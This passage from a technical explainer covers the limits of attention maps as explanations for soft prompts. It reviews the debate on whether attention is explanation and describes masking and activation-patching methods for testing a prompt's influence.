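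Suppose each input consists of "Review:" followed by 25 words, one of which decides the answer. In every example, the position that predicts the answer gives 0.10 of its attention to the colon, 0.50 to the decisive word and 0.40 to the other 24 words combined. The decisive word is equally likely to be anywhere in the review. Averaged over many reviews, each of the 25 positions gets (0.50 + 0.40) / 25 = 0.036, while the colon keeps its 0.10. The colon is therefore nearly three times as bright as any review position in the averaged map, although the decisive word got five times as much attention as the colon in every example.

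Template words can stand out in an averaged map simply because they fall at the same positions across examples. In Liu and colleagues' averaged maps, the input tokens that attract strong attention include "sentence", "1" and ":", which are fixed parts of the task's template.

Soft-prompt columns have the same advantage. The seventh learned vector occupies the same position in every example, so its column keeps its full average weight, while the weight on important words spreads over many columns. When inputs differ in length, template words at the end of the text also no longer line up, and padding tokens can add zeros to the later columns.

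It's better to group the columns by role before averaging, with separate totals for each example's weights on the soft prompt, the template, the input's own words and any sink. These totals mean the same thing in every example. Recording each example's highest weight on any input word would also recover the 0.50 in the review example.

Grouping solves the alignment problem, but an average still can't show how a head responds to particular inputs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaced heads' actual attention with their average attention over a large body of text. Early in training, this did almost no harm for frequent kinds of query. Later, context-specific attention became important to the model's behaviour. The heads that departed most from their averages included those that earlier research had linked to learning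 from examples in the prompt.

A single head can also do unrelated jobs in different texts. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from the second part of a long word to the first, and from one line break to the previous one. An average over a varied dataset would blend all three patterns.

Averaging over the rows of a map can hide differences too. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such differences matter for a soft prompt that makes gpt-oss better at maths. When only the response tokens could attend to the soft prompt, the model kept 80% of the improvement. It kept only 28% when the researchers gave every response token the same average of what these tokens read from the soft prompt in layer 5. They averaged vectors rather than attention weights, and tested just one soft prompt, so the exact size of the drop may not carry over. But the result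 suggests that different response tokens need different information from the soft prompt, which a map averaged over rows can't show.

### Showing more than the mean

The simplest alternative is a grid with one cell per head, layers down the side and heads across the top, coloured by the prompt mass at the position that predicts the answer. For GPT-2 small this takes 144 cells, and the head with a prompt mass of 0.90 is easy to spot. The full maps of the few most unusual heads can go next to the grid. HeadVis is similar, with a scatter plot of all heads that leads to each head's attention patterns on individual texts.

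Where there is room for only a few numbers, the spread and the maximum can separate the two cases from the start of this section:

| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head at 0.90, 143 at 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.90 |
| All 144 heads at 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |

The maximum attention to a soft prompt across heads means little without the same maximum for an untrained soft prompt, because among a thousand heads at least one may well attend strongly to any soft prompt. Taking the maximum separately for each cell of a map also produces a map that no single head produced, with rows that can add up to far more than 1.

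### Learning how much each head should count

Another alternative keeps a single combined map but gives the heads different weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn these weights from ablations, in which they block attention to parts of the text and measure how the probability of the model's response changes. Their method, AT2, gives each source, such as a token or sentence, the score

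$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the response tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned weight for that head. Equal weights would reproduce the plain average, and training starts from there.

For training, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each, removing each token with probability one half. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. They then adjusted the head weights so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens followed the measured probabilities as closely as possible. Scoring a new text needs no further ablations and takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

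They compared AT2 with the plain average on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently did better on both measures. It also roughly matched a method that runs many fresh ablations for every example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did quite poorly.

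Averaging with equal weights can fail, as one example shows. When asked for a player's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini listed three distances. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers in the source text, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts. In the plain average, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

Head weights learned on general instruction data worked about as well as weights learned on the task itself. The code and ready-made head weights for a few popular models are on PyPI, the public index of Python software. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images, using one attention feature for each of 1,152 heads.

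AT2 has limits that matter for soft prompts. It adds up the separate effects of tokens, so it can't capture the effect of two tokens that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention helps produce the model's whole predicted distribution. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model probably attends to tokens relevant to each, whichever word it then produces. In their experiments they scored ordinary text, and a soft prompt might change which heads are informative. Anyone applying AT2 to a soft prompt should therefore relearn the head weights with the prompt in place and include its positions among the sources.

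### When an average is enough

An average is enough when the claim is about the average, such as how much of a layer's attention goes to a sink. Aleksandrov and colleagues make such claims and state that they averaged over heads, reading positions from position 3 onwards, and 200 test texts.

Averaging can also work for ranking the tokens of a long text. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that in long texts many heads, particularly in deeper layers, concentrate on largely the same tokens and differ mainly in how widely they spread their attention. An average over such heads should rank the tokens roughly correctly, though it hides how sharply each head focuses.

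Averages can also serve as a first comparison between a trained and an untrained soft prompt. If the averages differ, at least one head must differ, but if they are equal, individual heads may still differ.

A very low or very high mean limits how much attention individual heads can give the soft prompt, because attention weights lie between 0 and 1. For one position in one text, a mean of 0.0005 over 144 heads implies that no head gives the soft prompt more than 144 × 0.0005 = 0.072 of its attention. The mean of 0.026 in the first example sets no useful upper limit, since 144 × 0.026 is well above 1. A mean of 0.94 implies that at most 12% of the heads give the soft prompt less than half of their attention.

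## What tests of attention weights as explanations have found

Even in the right head and layer, a high attention weight doesn't show that the answer depended on the position that received it. Since 2019, researchers have tested how often positions with high weight also have high influence, at first on models simpler than transformers. In most of these models, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards) produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages the vectors, and a small final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has a single attention map with one row, with no heads or layers to average over.

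### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They used two other measures. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed very slightly, and leave-one-out removes the word and records the change. For each text, they compared the rankings of the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranges in the table cover the two classes of each dataset:

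| | Attention vs gradient, BiLSTM | Attention vs leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention vs gradient, each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Irrelevant words could add noise to these rankings. But the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other more than with the attention rankings, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

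Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words largely determine the prediction in those cases.

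Similarity among the vectors may explain much of this. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites later work that found a BiLSTM's vectors to be very similar across positions. If the vectors are nearly the same, changing the weights barely changes their weighted average.

### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier test by asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and reran the final layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. In the main models, the last attention layer attended to whole sentences.

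On the topic questions, they compared erasing the most attended sentence with erasing a random one:

| Which erasure changed the decision | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Only the most attended sentence | 8.7% |
| Only the random sentence | 1.3% |
| Either one | 0.5% |
| Neither | 89.6% |

Erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision clearly more often than erasing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of texts across the four datasets, neither erasure changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same difficulty with parts of a model. If two parts do the same job, removing either has little effect, though removing both may have a large one.

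To allow for this, Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, ordering the items by gradient required fewer removals than ordering them by attention for over half of the texts. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Jain and Wallace's last column shows a similar pattern. Attention weights are a better guide to the words when each vector still represents only its own word.

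### What the 2019 reply rescues

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention, so unsurprisingly, changing the weights had little effect. When they forced the model to weight every word equally, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task.

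They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. On film review sentences, the attention weights stayed much the same. On the negative diabetes cases, the weights varied so much with the seed alone that Jain and Wallace's very different adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

Their other main objection was that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. The table gives F1 scores, and the distance between the two sets of weights, which can't exceed 0.69:

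| | Original model | Equal weights | Trained adversary | Distance of adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |

Models with quite different attention can predict equally well, though matching predictions over a whole dataset was harder than Jain and Wallace's separate searches for each input had suggested.

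In a final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On full film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another network, so it can't show that the original model's answer depended on a particular word with a high weight.

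The trained adversaries have different parameters from the original model, so they may work differently, and both models' maps could be accurate. They show only that you can't tell from a model's correct predictions which words it relied on.

### Changing attention and nothing else

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten raised a more philosophical objection in 2020 that applies to all these experiments. According to Bastings and Filippova's summary, they argued that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while holding the others fixed, which is impossible for attention in a deep network. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so lowering one means raising another. In a transformer, changing one layer's weights also changes the vectors that later layers receive, which changes their attention too.

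This is a good reason not to treat attention as a separate cause, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about a specific edit. If blocking one position from attending to another lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.4, that drop is the effect of the edit, including everything the edit changed later in the computation.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) distinguish two ways to test the importance of words. Both alter the words' input vectors. One keeps the attention weights from the original run, so it mainly measures the information that the words carry. The other lets the model recompute its attention, so its result also includes the effect of any change in where the model attends. The two can give different answers without either being wrong, so a study needs to describe precisely what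 it edited.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that most people who plot attention want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that saliency methods address this directly. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes a single step. Gradients are nearly as easy to obtain as attention weights, requiring one line of code and one backward pass through the model.

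The output's sensitivity to an input differs from the input's saliency, which is how much it contributes to the output. Suppose a model computes $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the inputs are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the output is more sensitive to the first input. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, which correctly attributes the whole output to the second input.

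Saliency methods also have problems. Removing a word creates an unusual text, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which treats faithfulness as agreement with a specified set of interventions, objects that perturbation methods use inputs unlike the training data and that gradients describe much smaller changes than the ones people test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test on images in which many saliency methods produced similar maps for a properly trained model and for one trained on random labels.

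Chaszczewicz also cites work that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, so disagreement with the gradient is by itself weak evidence against attention. The erasure results are stronger evidence because they measure the effect on the prediction.

### A computed "efficient attention"

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention by removing the part of each row of attention weights that can't affect the head's output. Suppose three positions have scalar values of 1, 0 and −1. The rows (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 0. They differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), which adds nothing to the output and leaves the sum of the weights unchanged. Removing that component turns both rows into (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which Naim and Asher call the efficient attention.

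Different attention weights can give exactly the same output whenever the number of positions a head attends to exceeds the number of entries in its value vectors by more than one. For a head with 128-entry value vectors, that means more than 129 positions. A 500-position prefix is enough even without any text, so attention could be divided within the prefix in many different ways without changing the output.

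Efficient weights can be negative, so they can't always be read as shares. With the same three values, attention weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become efficient weights of 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Naim and Asher's proof that efficient weights can't be negative therefore fails.

Naim and Asher's experiments used recurrent and other simple classifiers, although their argument is about transformers. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra requires. If the original and adversarial weights had given the head the same output, their efficient versions would also have been identical. Naim and Asher call the remaining differences negligible, but the differences range from 0.15 to 0.70 on one of their own measures. In another test, they replaced every weight $a$ with $1-a$ and found that predictions changed. This is not surprising, because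 for a text of 179 words the new weights sum to 178 without rescaling.

Efficient attention is useful for showing that two different rows of attention weights can produce the same head output. However, it describes only how the weights relate to one head's output, not whether the model's answer depends on that head. It can also hide which positions the head read from, as the three equal weights in the example do.

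### Which results carry over to transformers

The algebra behind the alternative rows applies directly to transformers, because a transformer head also outputs a weighted sum. Transformers also have the problem of mixed vectors, because from the second layer on, every head reads vectors that already combine information from several positions. In the recurrent models, attention did worst under this condition.

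The finding that equal weights do little harm probably doesn't carry over to a whole transformer, because a transformer moves information between words only through attention, while a BiLSTM does so before its attention layer. Even in older models, the result depended on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which equal weights badly damaged a translation model, while random weights hardly affected text classifiers. A single transformer head may still be dispensable, since many others work in parallel.

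The correlation values don't carry over to transformers. They compare the importance of words with the attention map in models that have only one. A transformer may have a thousand maps, and the correlation depends on the choice of map.

### Tests on large language models

Recent tests of language models mostly choose the last layer. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared attribution methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They randomly masked parts of the input vectors according to each method's scores and measured how the predictions changed. In the table, 0 means no better than random scores, and higher is better:

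| | Completing known facts | Continuing biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the input) | 0.46 | 3.67 |

The measure that makes attention look bad here favours methods that give high scores to many words. Huang and Chan show this with film reviews, where random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention. Random scores preserved the prediction better (0.132, against 0.052 for attention), largely because they kept more of the text.

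Huang and Chan corrected the measure so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Sufficiency measures how well the high-scoring words preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much removing them changes it. Each cell gives the averages for the two models:

| | Last-layer attention | Gradient × input | Random scores |
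|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.49 and 0.46 | 0.50 and 0.47 | 0.43 and 0.37 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.77 and 0.51 | 0.88 and 0.49 | 0.78 and 0.50 |

Attention now does about as well as gradients on sufficiency, and both beat random scores. On comprehensiveness, attention is no better than random scores on average. In the model with the higher figures, that tie is due to one dataset, BoolQ. On the other four datasets, attention averages 0.57 and random scores average 0.50. So a map of last-layer attention contains some information about which words matter, but it isn't reliable enough to explain a single answer.

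Neither study tests all the information in attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues predicted the effects of removing text much better when they learned how much each attention head should count.

Attention can also look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads, so one or two heads may have behaved differently.

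A head with sharply focused attention isn't necessarily important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The heads' attention was equally concentrated, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

The gap between apparent and actual importance also appears outside attention. *reward-lens* (2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's replies. For each of 64 components, it compares the component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of altering that component. In six comparisons, the rank correlation between the two measures never rose above 0.3, and it was negative in three. Late feed-forward blocks made the largest direct contributions, but altering early layers often had the largest effects.

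### Right about primes, wrong about which primes

A small transformer trained on number theory, though not a language model, gives an unusually clear example because mathematicians know which inputs should matter. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer encoders with about 500,000 parameters to classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input was 128 numbers calculated from the curve, in positions 1 to 128, and the models were right about 99% of the time.

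The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, so a good method should rely mainly on the primes. The attention weights fit this well, since 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models attended more to prime positions than to the rest.

Konda then tested one model by patching, or copying the state at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. An effect of 1 would mean that the output moved all the way to its value for the rank-0 curve.

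| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but got almost no attention in this head, while position 11 got the most attention of these five and had little effect. Positions 9, 25 and 26, which aren't prime, were also among the ten with the largest effects. Attention weights therefore indicated what kind of input had large effects, but didn't reliably pick out the individual inputs that did.

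The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. The weights come from one of four heads in the layer, while patching captures every route from a position to the answer. Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 drew the most attention across all layers, but gives the weight of position 31 in only this head, so another head may have attended to it. The effect of patching also depends on how much the two curves differ at a position, so patching a number that is similar in both will have a small effect even if the model relies on it.

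### How the arguments apply to soft prompts

None of these studies tested soft prompts, which differ from words in ways that change the argument. Words vary from text to text, so a word can help explain why two reviews get different labels. A soft prompt at the start of a decoder's input is the same for every review, so it can't explain that difference by itself.

Copying the soft prompt's states from one review to another, as Konda did with curves, wouldn't show whether the model relies on the prompt. The states are identical in both reviews, so the effect would be exactly zero even if the model couldn't do the task without the prompt.

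Training gives a reason to expect the soft prompt as a whole to matter. If training changed only the soft prompt, any improvement over the unprompted model must come from it, and comparing task scores with and without the prompt is enough to show that improvement. Wiegreffe and Pinter's warning about unnecessary attention also applies here. If the model does equally well without the soft prompt, there is no improvement for an attention map to explain.

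Training rewards correct predictions, whether or not the attention weights match each token's influence on the output. A soft prompt can work mainly through its value vectors, as in Petrov and colleagues' four-task model, so the brightest column or head in an attention map may not be the most important.

Averaged gradients could also make a very important soft prompt look irrelevant. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to the soft prompt is close to zero on average over the training examples. Small changes to the prompt no longer help, but removing it might still ruin the answers. Replacing a prefix key with zeros doesn't remove it, because a token with a score of 0 still receives a share of the attention. Beside three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −1, that share would be 0.10.

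Readers have no expectations about individual learned vectors, so an attention map would seem just as plausible to them if the twelfth vector were bright instead of the seventh. In prefix-tuning, the numbering of the vectors may be arbitrary. If the code adds no position information to the learned keys, swapping positions 7 and 12, keys and values together, leaves every prediction unchanged. This is true even if they are swapped in one layer and not the next, so a column that stays bright at position 7 through several layers needn't represent the same thing in each.

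## Testing the prompt's influence by intervention

An intervention changes one part of a run to measure the effect on the output, so it can show that the output depended on that part, which an attention map can't. For a soft prompt, it makes sense to choose an output measure, remove the whole prompt, then block other positions from attending to it, and then test single layers and heads. If removing the whole prompt doesn't change the output, there is little reason to look for the head that attends to it.

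### Choosing an output measure

The measure determines which effect the later steps trace. In their work on toxic comments, Aleksandrov and colleagues first used a strict score that required the labels in a fixed order. When they ignored the order, the optimised text instruction lost most of its advantage over the starting instruction, while the soft prompts and prefixes kept theirs. Tracing the instruction's strict score would therefore have mostly shown how the model orders its labels.

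Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it can miss partial effects. Finer measures use logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before the final softmax turns them into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend trying several measures, but they trust the logit difference between the right and wrong answers most. Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. For example, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to only 0.7%, but from 30% to 76%.

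A logit difference can also rise only because the wrong answer became less likely. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a record such as "12 hours", followed by an update that changed the number to 18 without repeating the unit. Hiding the old record made all eight models prefer the new value more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit and others didn't stop writing.

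Another option is the KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. It doesn't require choosing answers in advance, but it counts every difference, including differences of style.

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, used prompt tuning to make models reverse correct judgments about syllogisms, for instance from "valid" to "invalid". In one model, adding 2 to the score of the target answer, with no soft prompt, flipped 78% of the valid cases. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a soft prompt changed how the model reasons.

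The unmodified run also needs repeating, to see how much the measure varies without any intervention. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, found that 7 to 11% of episodes succeeded in only one of two runs of the same robot-control model, because some of the arithmetic on graphics processors isn't deterministic.

### Removing the whole prompt

Deleting a soft prompt moves the text after it to earlier positions, while masking it in every layer leaves that text where it was. In a model with rotary position encoding, these two methods of removal should give nearly the same output. If they don't, the mask may still let some attention reach the soft prompt, or deletion may have brought text before the prompt closer to the text after it.

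If removing the soft prompt changes the output, the output depended on the prompt. This doesn't show that the training mattered, because any added vectors can disturb a model. Chen compared trained soft prompts with random ones of the same length and norm. On syllogisms with new wordings or rephrased instructions, the trained prompts flipped 54 to 56% of Gemma 4 31B's targeted answers, while the random ones flipped under 1%.

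If the intervention doesn't change the output, the soft prompt may have no effect that the measure can detect, or the rest of the context may supply the same information. A soft prompt trained to make a model answer in one word will look useless if the template also asks for one word, so it's worth repeating the test without that instruction.

The mask has to be in place from the start. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about facts that a later update had replaced. It answered 88% of the questions correctly with full access to the text and 74% when the old records were hidden only from the question onwards. When they also recomputed the states of the later text with the records hidden and positions unchanged, accuracy fell to 33%. Those states had been computed while the records were still visible, so they contained information from the records that the late mask didn't remove.

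If the code masks a soft prompt only once the model starts generating, the prompt can still influence the output through the question's hidden states, which were computed while the prompt was unmasked. That run therefore tests the effect of blocking the generated tokens' direct attention to the prompt, rather than the effect of removing the prompt entirely.

### Blocking a route

To block a route, the code sets the scores of chosen cells to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow to fill the row. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) writes out the equivalent operation on the weights:

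$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_k m_{ik}\,a_{ik}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 0 for a masked cell and 1 for any other. For a masked soft prompt, this is the rescaling used earlier to compare maps, but here the head computes its output with the rescaled weights.

Masking a soft prompt in an attention head removes what the prompt added and makes the head read more from everything else. If the prompt held 0.9 of the head's attention, masking it multiplies the other weights by 10. If accuracy then falls, the model may have depended on the prompt's content, or the head may have been nearly idle and now adds material that it used to leave out. Zeroing the prompt's value vectors, as Aleksandrov and colleagues did with their prefixes, helps to separate these explanations because it removes the content but leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. If masking lowers accuracy and zeroing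 doesn't, the prompt was probably useful in that head mainly as a place to put attention.

Replacing a value with a different one tests something different from the other two edits. Zheng and colleagues tried all three edits on the first and last of the 50 action tokens that their robot-control model processes together, using 250 paired episodes. The baseline success rate was 45.2%.

| Edit | Change in success, percentage points |
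|---|---|
| Mask the two end tokens | +3.2 |
| Set their values to zero | +2.8 |
| Give their values the direction from another scene | −3.6 |
| Do the same to two tokens near the start | −28.4 |

A wrong value can do more damage than a missing one, so harm from a replacement doesn't prove that the model needed the original. The confidence interval for masking ran from −1.5 to +7.9 points, so this "null" result rules out a large loss but not a moderate gain. Zeroing the value of the input's opening marker raised success by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another.

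Average accuracy can hide a mask's effects. If the mask corrects 40 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones, accuracy stays the same. *Back to the Question* (2026), which blocks attention from text to distracting images in layers 9 to 17 of a vision-language model, reports corrected and spoiled answers separately. Separate counts would also be useful for soft prompts, which often help on some questions and hurt on others.

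When a soft prompt precedes a question, two attention masks are especially informative. The first lets only the response tokens attend to the prompt. The second lets only the question tokens attend to it, so the prompt can influence the response only by changing the question's hidden states.

### Who reads a maths prompt

Zhang and colleagues applied both masks to a 256-vector soft prompt for a maths model based on gpt-oss-20b. The model with the soft prompt (the student) was trained to imitate a stronger version of itself (the teacher), which had gone through reinforcement learning on maths.

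They used 60 written solutions, 40 by the teacher and 20 by the prompted student, cut to at most 4,096 tokens. Every model read the same solutions, and at each position the researchers compared its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The average KL divergence from the teacher was 0.213 for the student alone and 0.032 with the soft prompt. For a masked run with divergence $D$, the share of the improvement that remains is

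$$K = \frac{0.213 - D}{0.213 - 0.032} = \frac{0.213 - D}{0.181}$$

Zhang and colleagues report the shares, and the formula gives the divergence that each one implies:

| Which tokens can read the soft prompt | Share kept | Implied divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Response and input | 100% | 0.032 |
| Response only | 80% | 0.068 |
| Input only | 33% | 0.153 |
| None | about 1% | 0.211 |

The last row checks the method. With both routes closed, the student should behave as if it had no soft prompt, and it nearly does. The masks therefore work as intended, and the 256 extra positions have little effect by themselves.

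The two middle shares add up to 113%, so they can't be read as parts of one total. Each route's contribution depends on whether the other is open. Opening the response route adds 79 points if the input route is closed and 67 if it is open. Opening the input route adds 32 points if the response route is closed and 20 if it is open. The response route contributes more in both cases.

The two shares can add up to more than 100% even if no information travels by both routes, so the extra 13 points don't establish any overlap. For small differences, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in logits. Suppose each route closes a separate half of the gap in logits. With only one route open, half of the gap remains, so the divergence falls to about a quarter and the share kept is about 75%. The two shares then add up to about 150%. If the prompt affects the response only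 when both routes are open, both shares could instead be close to zero.

Taking square roots gives a rough correction. On that scale, response-only reading closes about 43% of the distance to the teacher, input-only reading 15%, and the full prompt 61%. The first two add up to 58%, close to the full prompt's 61%, so there is little sign that the two routes duplicate each other. This is only a sanity check, because it assumes that every change points towards the teacher.

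The 80% is firmer evidence than the 33%. Keeping most of the improvement shows that the unmasked route is nearly enough on its own. A large loss may mean that the mask blocked needed information, but it could also arise because the mask creates combinations that never occurred in training, such as a response that can't attend to the prompt following a question that could.

"Response only" also covers more than one path, since a token late in the solution can attend to the soft prompt directly or to an earlier response token that did. Even so, given this result, the first place to look in an attention map is the response rows in the prompt columns. The result also adds to the suggestion by Aleksandrov and colleagues that prompt tuning works by changing the states of ordinary tokens. Here, most of the effect didn't need any change in the question's states. Their task required a few labels and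 this one required thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the two prompts may well work differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that the response tokens read the soft prompt mainly in the early full-attention layers. The layer-5 test described earlier gave every response token the same average of what these tokens read from the prompt. This lowered the share kept from 80% to 28%, which implies a divergence of 0.162.

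The tokens' readings may differ partly in size. If one token has a prompt mass of 0.6 and another has none, averaging weakens the first token's reading and gives the second a reading it didn't have. Removing the layer-5 reading would be a useful comparison. If that also left about 28%, the average reading would be no better than no reading.

These figures all come from one soft prompt and 60 solutions, without confidence intervals, and the researchers call the finer comparisons between routes tentative. The prompt may also be unusual, because training hardly changed the directions of its vectors, while it changed them greatly in the soft prompts of the other five models they examined.

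The masking experiment has no task scores either, because the masked models never had to solve any problems. It measured how closely their next-token predictions matched the teacher's on existing solutions. A closer match should go along with solving more problems, but a model that keeps 80% of the improvement in matching could keep nearly all of the gain in accuracy or much less.

### Testing layers and heads

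Once the route of the soft prompt's influence is known, we can look for the layers and heads that carry it. A direct test is to mask the soft-prompt columns in one head at a time and record the change in output. Unlike removing the whole head, this still lets the head attend to the text.

Researchers can remove a head entirely by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Both methods can produce states that the later layers have never received, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend activation patching instead, which copies a state from one real run into another. For a soft prompt, the two runs use the same text with and without the prompt.

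The copying can go either way, and the results mean different things:

- Copying from the unprompted run into the prompted one tests whether a component is necessary. If the soft prompt's effect disappears, the model needed that component's prompted state.
- Copying from the prompted run into the unprompted one tests whether it is sufficient. If the effect appears without the soft prompt, that state was enough to produce it.

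If two heads pass on the same information from the soft prompt and either one is enough, removing the information from one head changes nothing. Both heads then look unimportant in the necessity test, while the sufficiency test finds both. If the answer needs both heads, each one fails the sufficiency test, but removing the information from either one breaks the answer. A null result in one test is therefore a reason to try the other, or to patch several heads together.

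Backup heads cause a similar problem because they do little until an earlier head fails, then partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 0.7 of the loss. A head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3 when removed. Other heads work against the right answer, so removing them improves the model's performance. A set of heads that leaves these out can seem to explain more than 100% of an effect.

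Chen applied patching to soft prompts in three models, copying states from the unprompted run into the prompted one. A soft prompt of $m$ vectors shifts each text token by $m$ positions, so the token at position $i$ in the unprompted run is at position $i+m$ in the prompted run. Copying states between positions with the same number would put them in the wrong place.

The measure was the share of the soft prompt's effect that a patch removes:

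$$R = \frac{M_{\text{prompted}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{prompted}} - M_{\text{unprompted}}}$$

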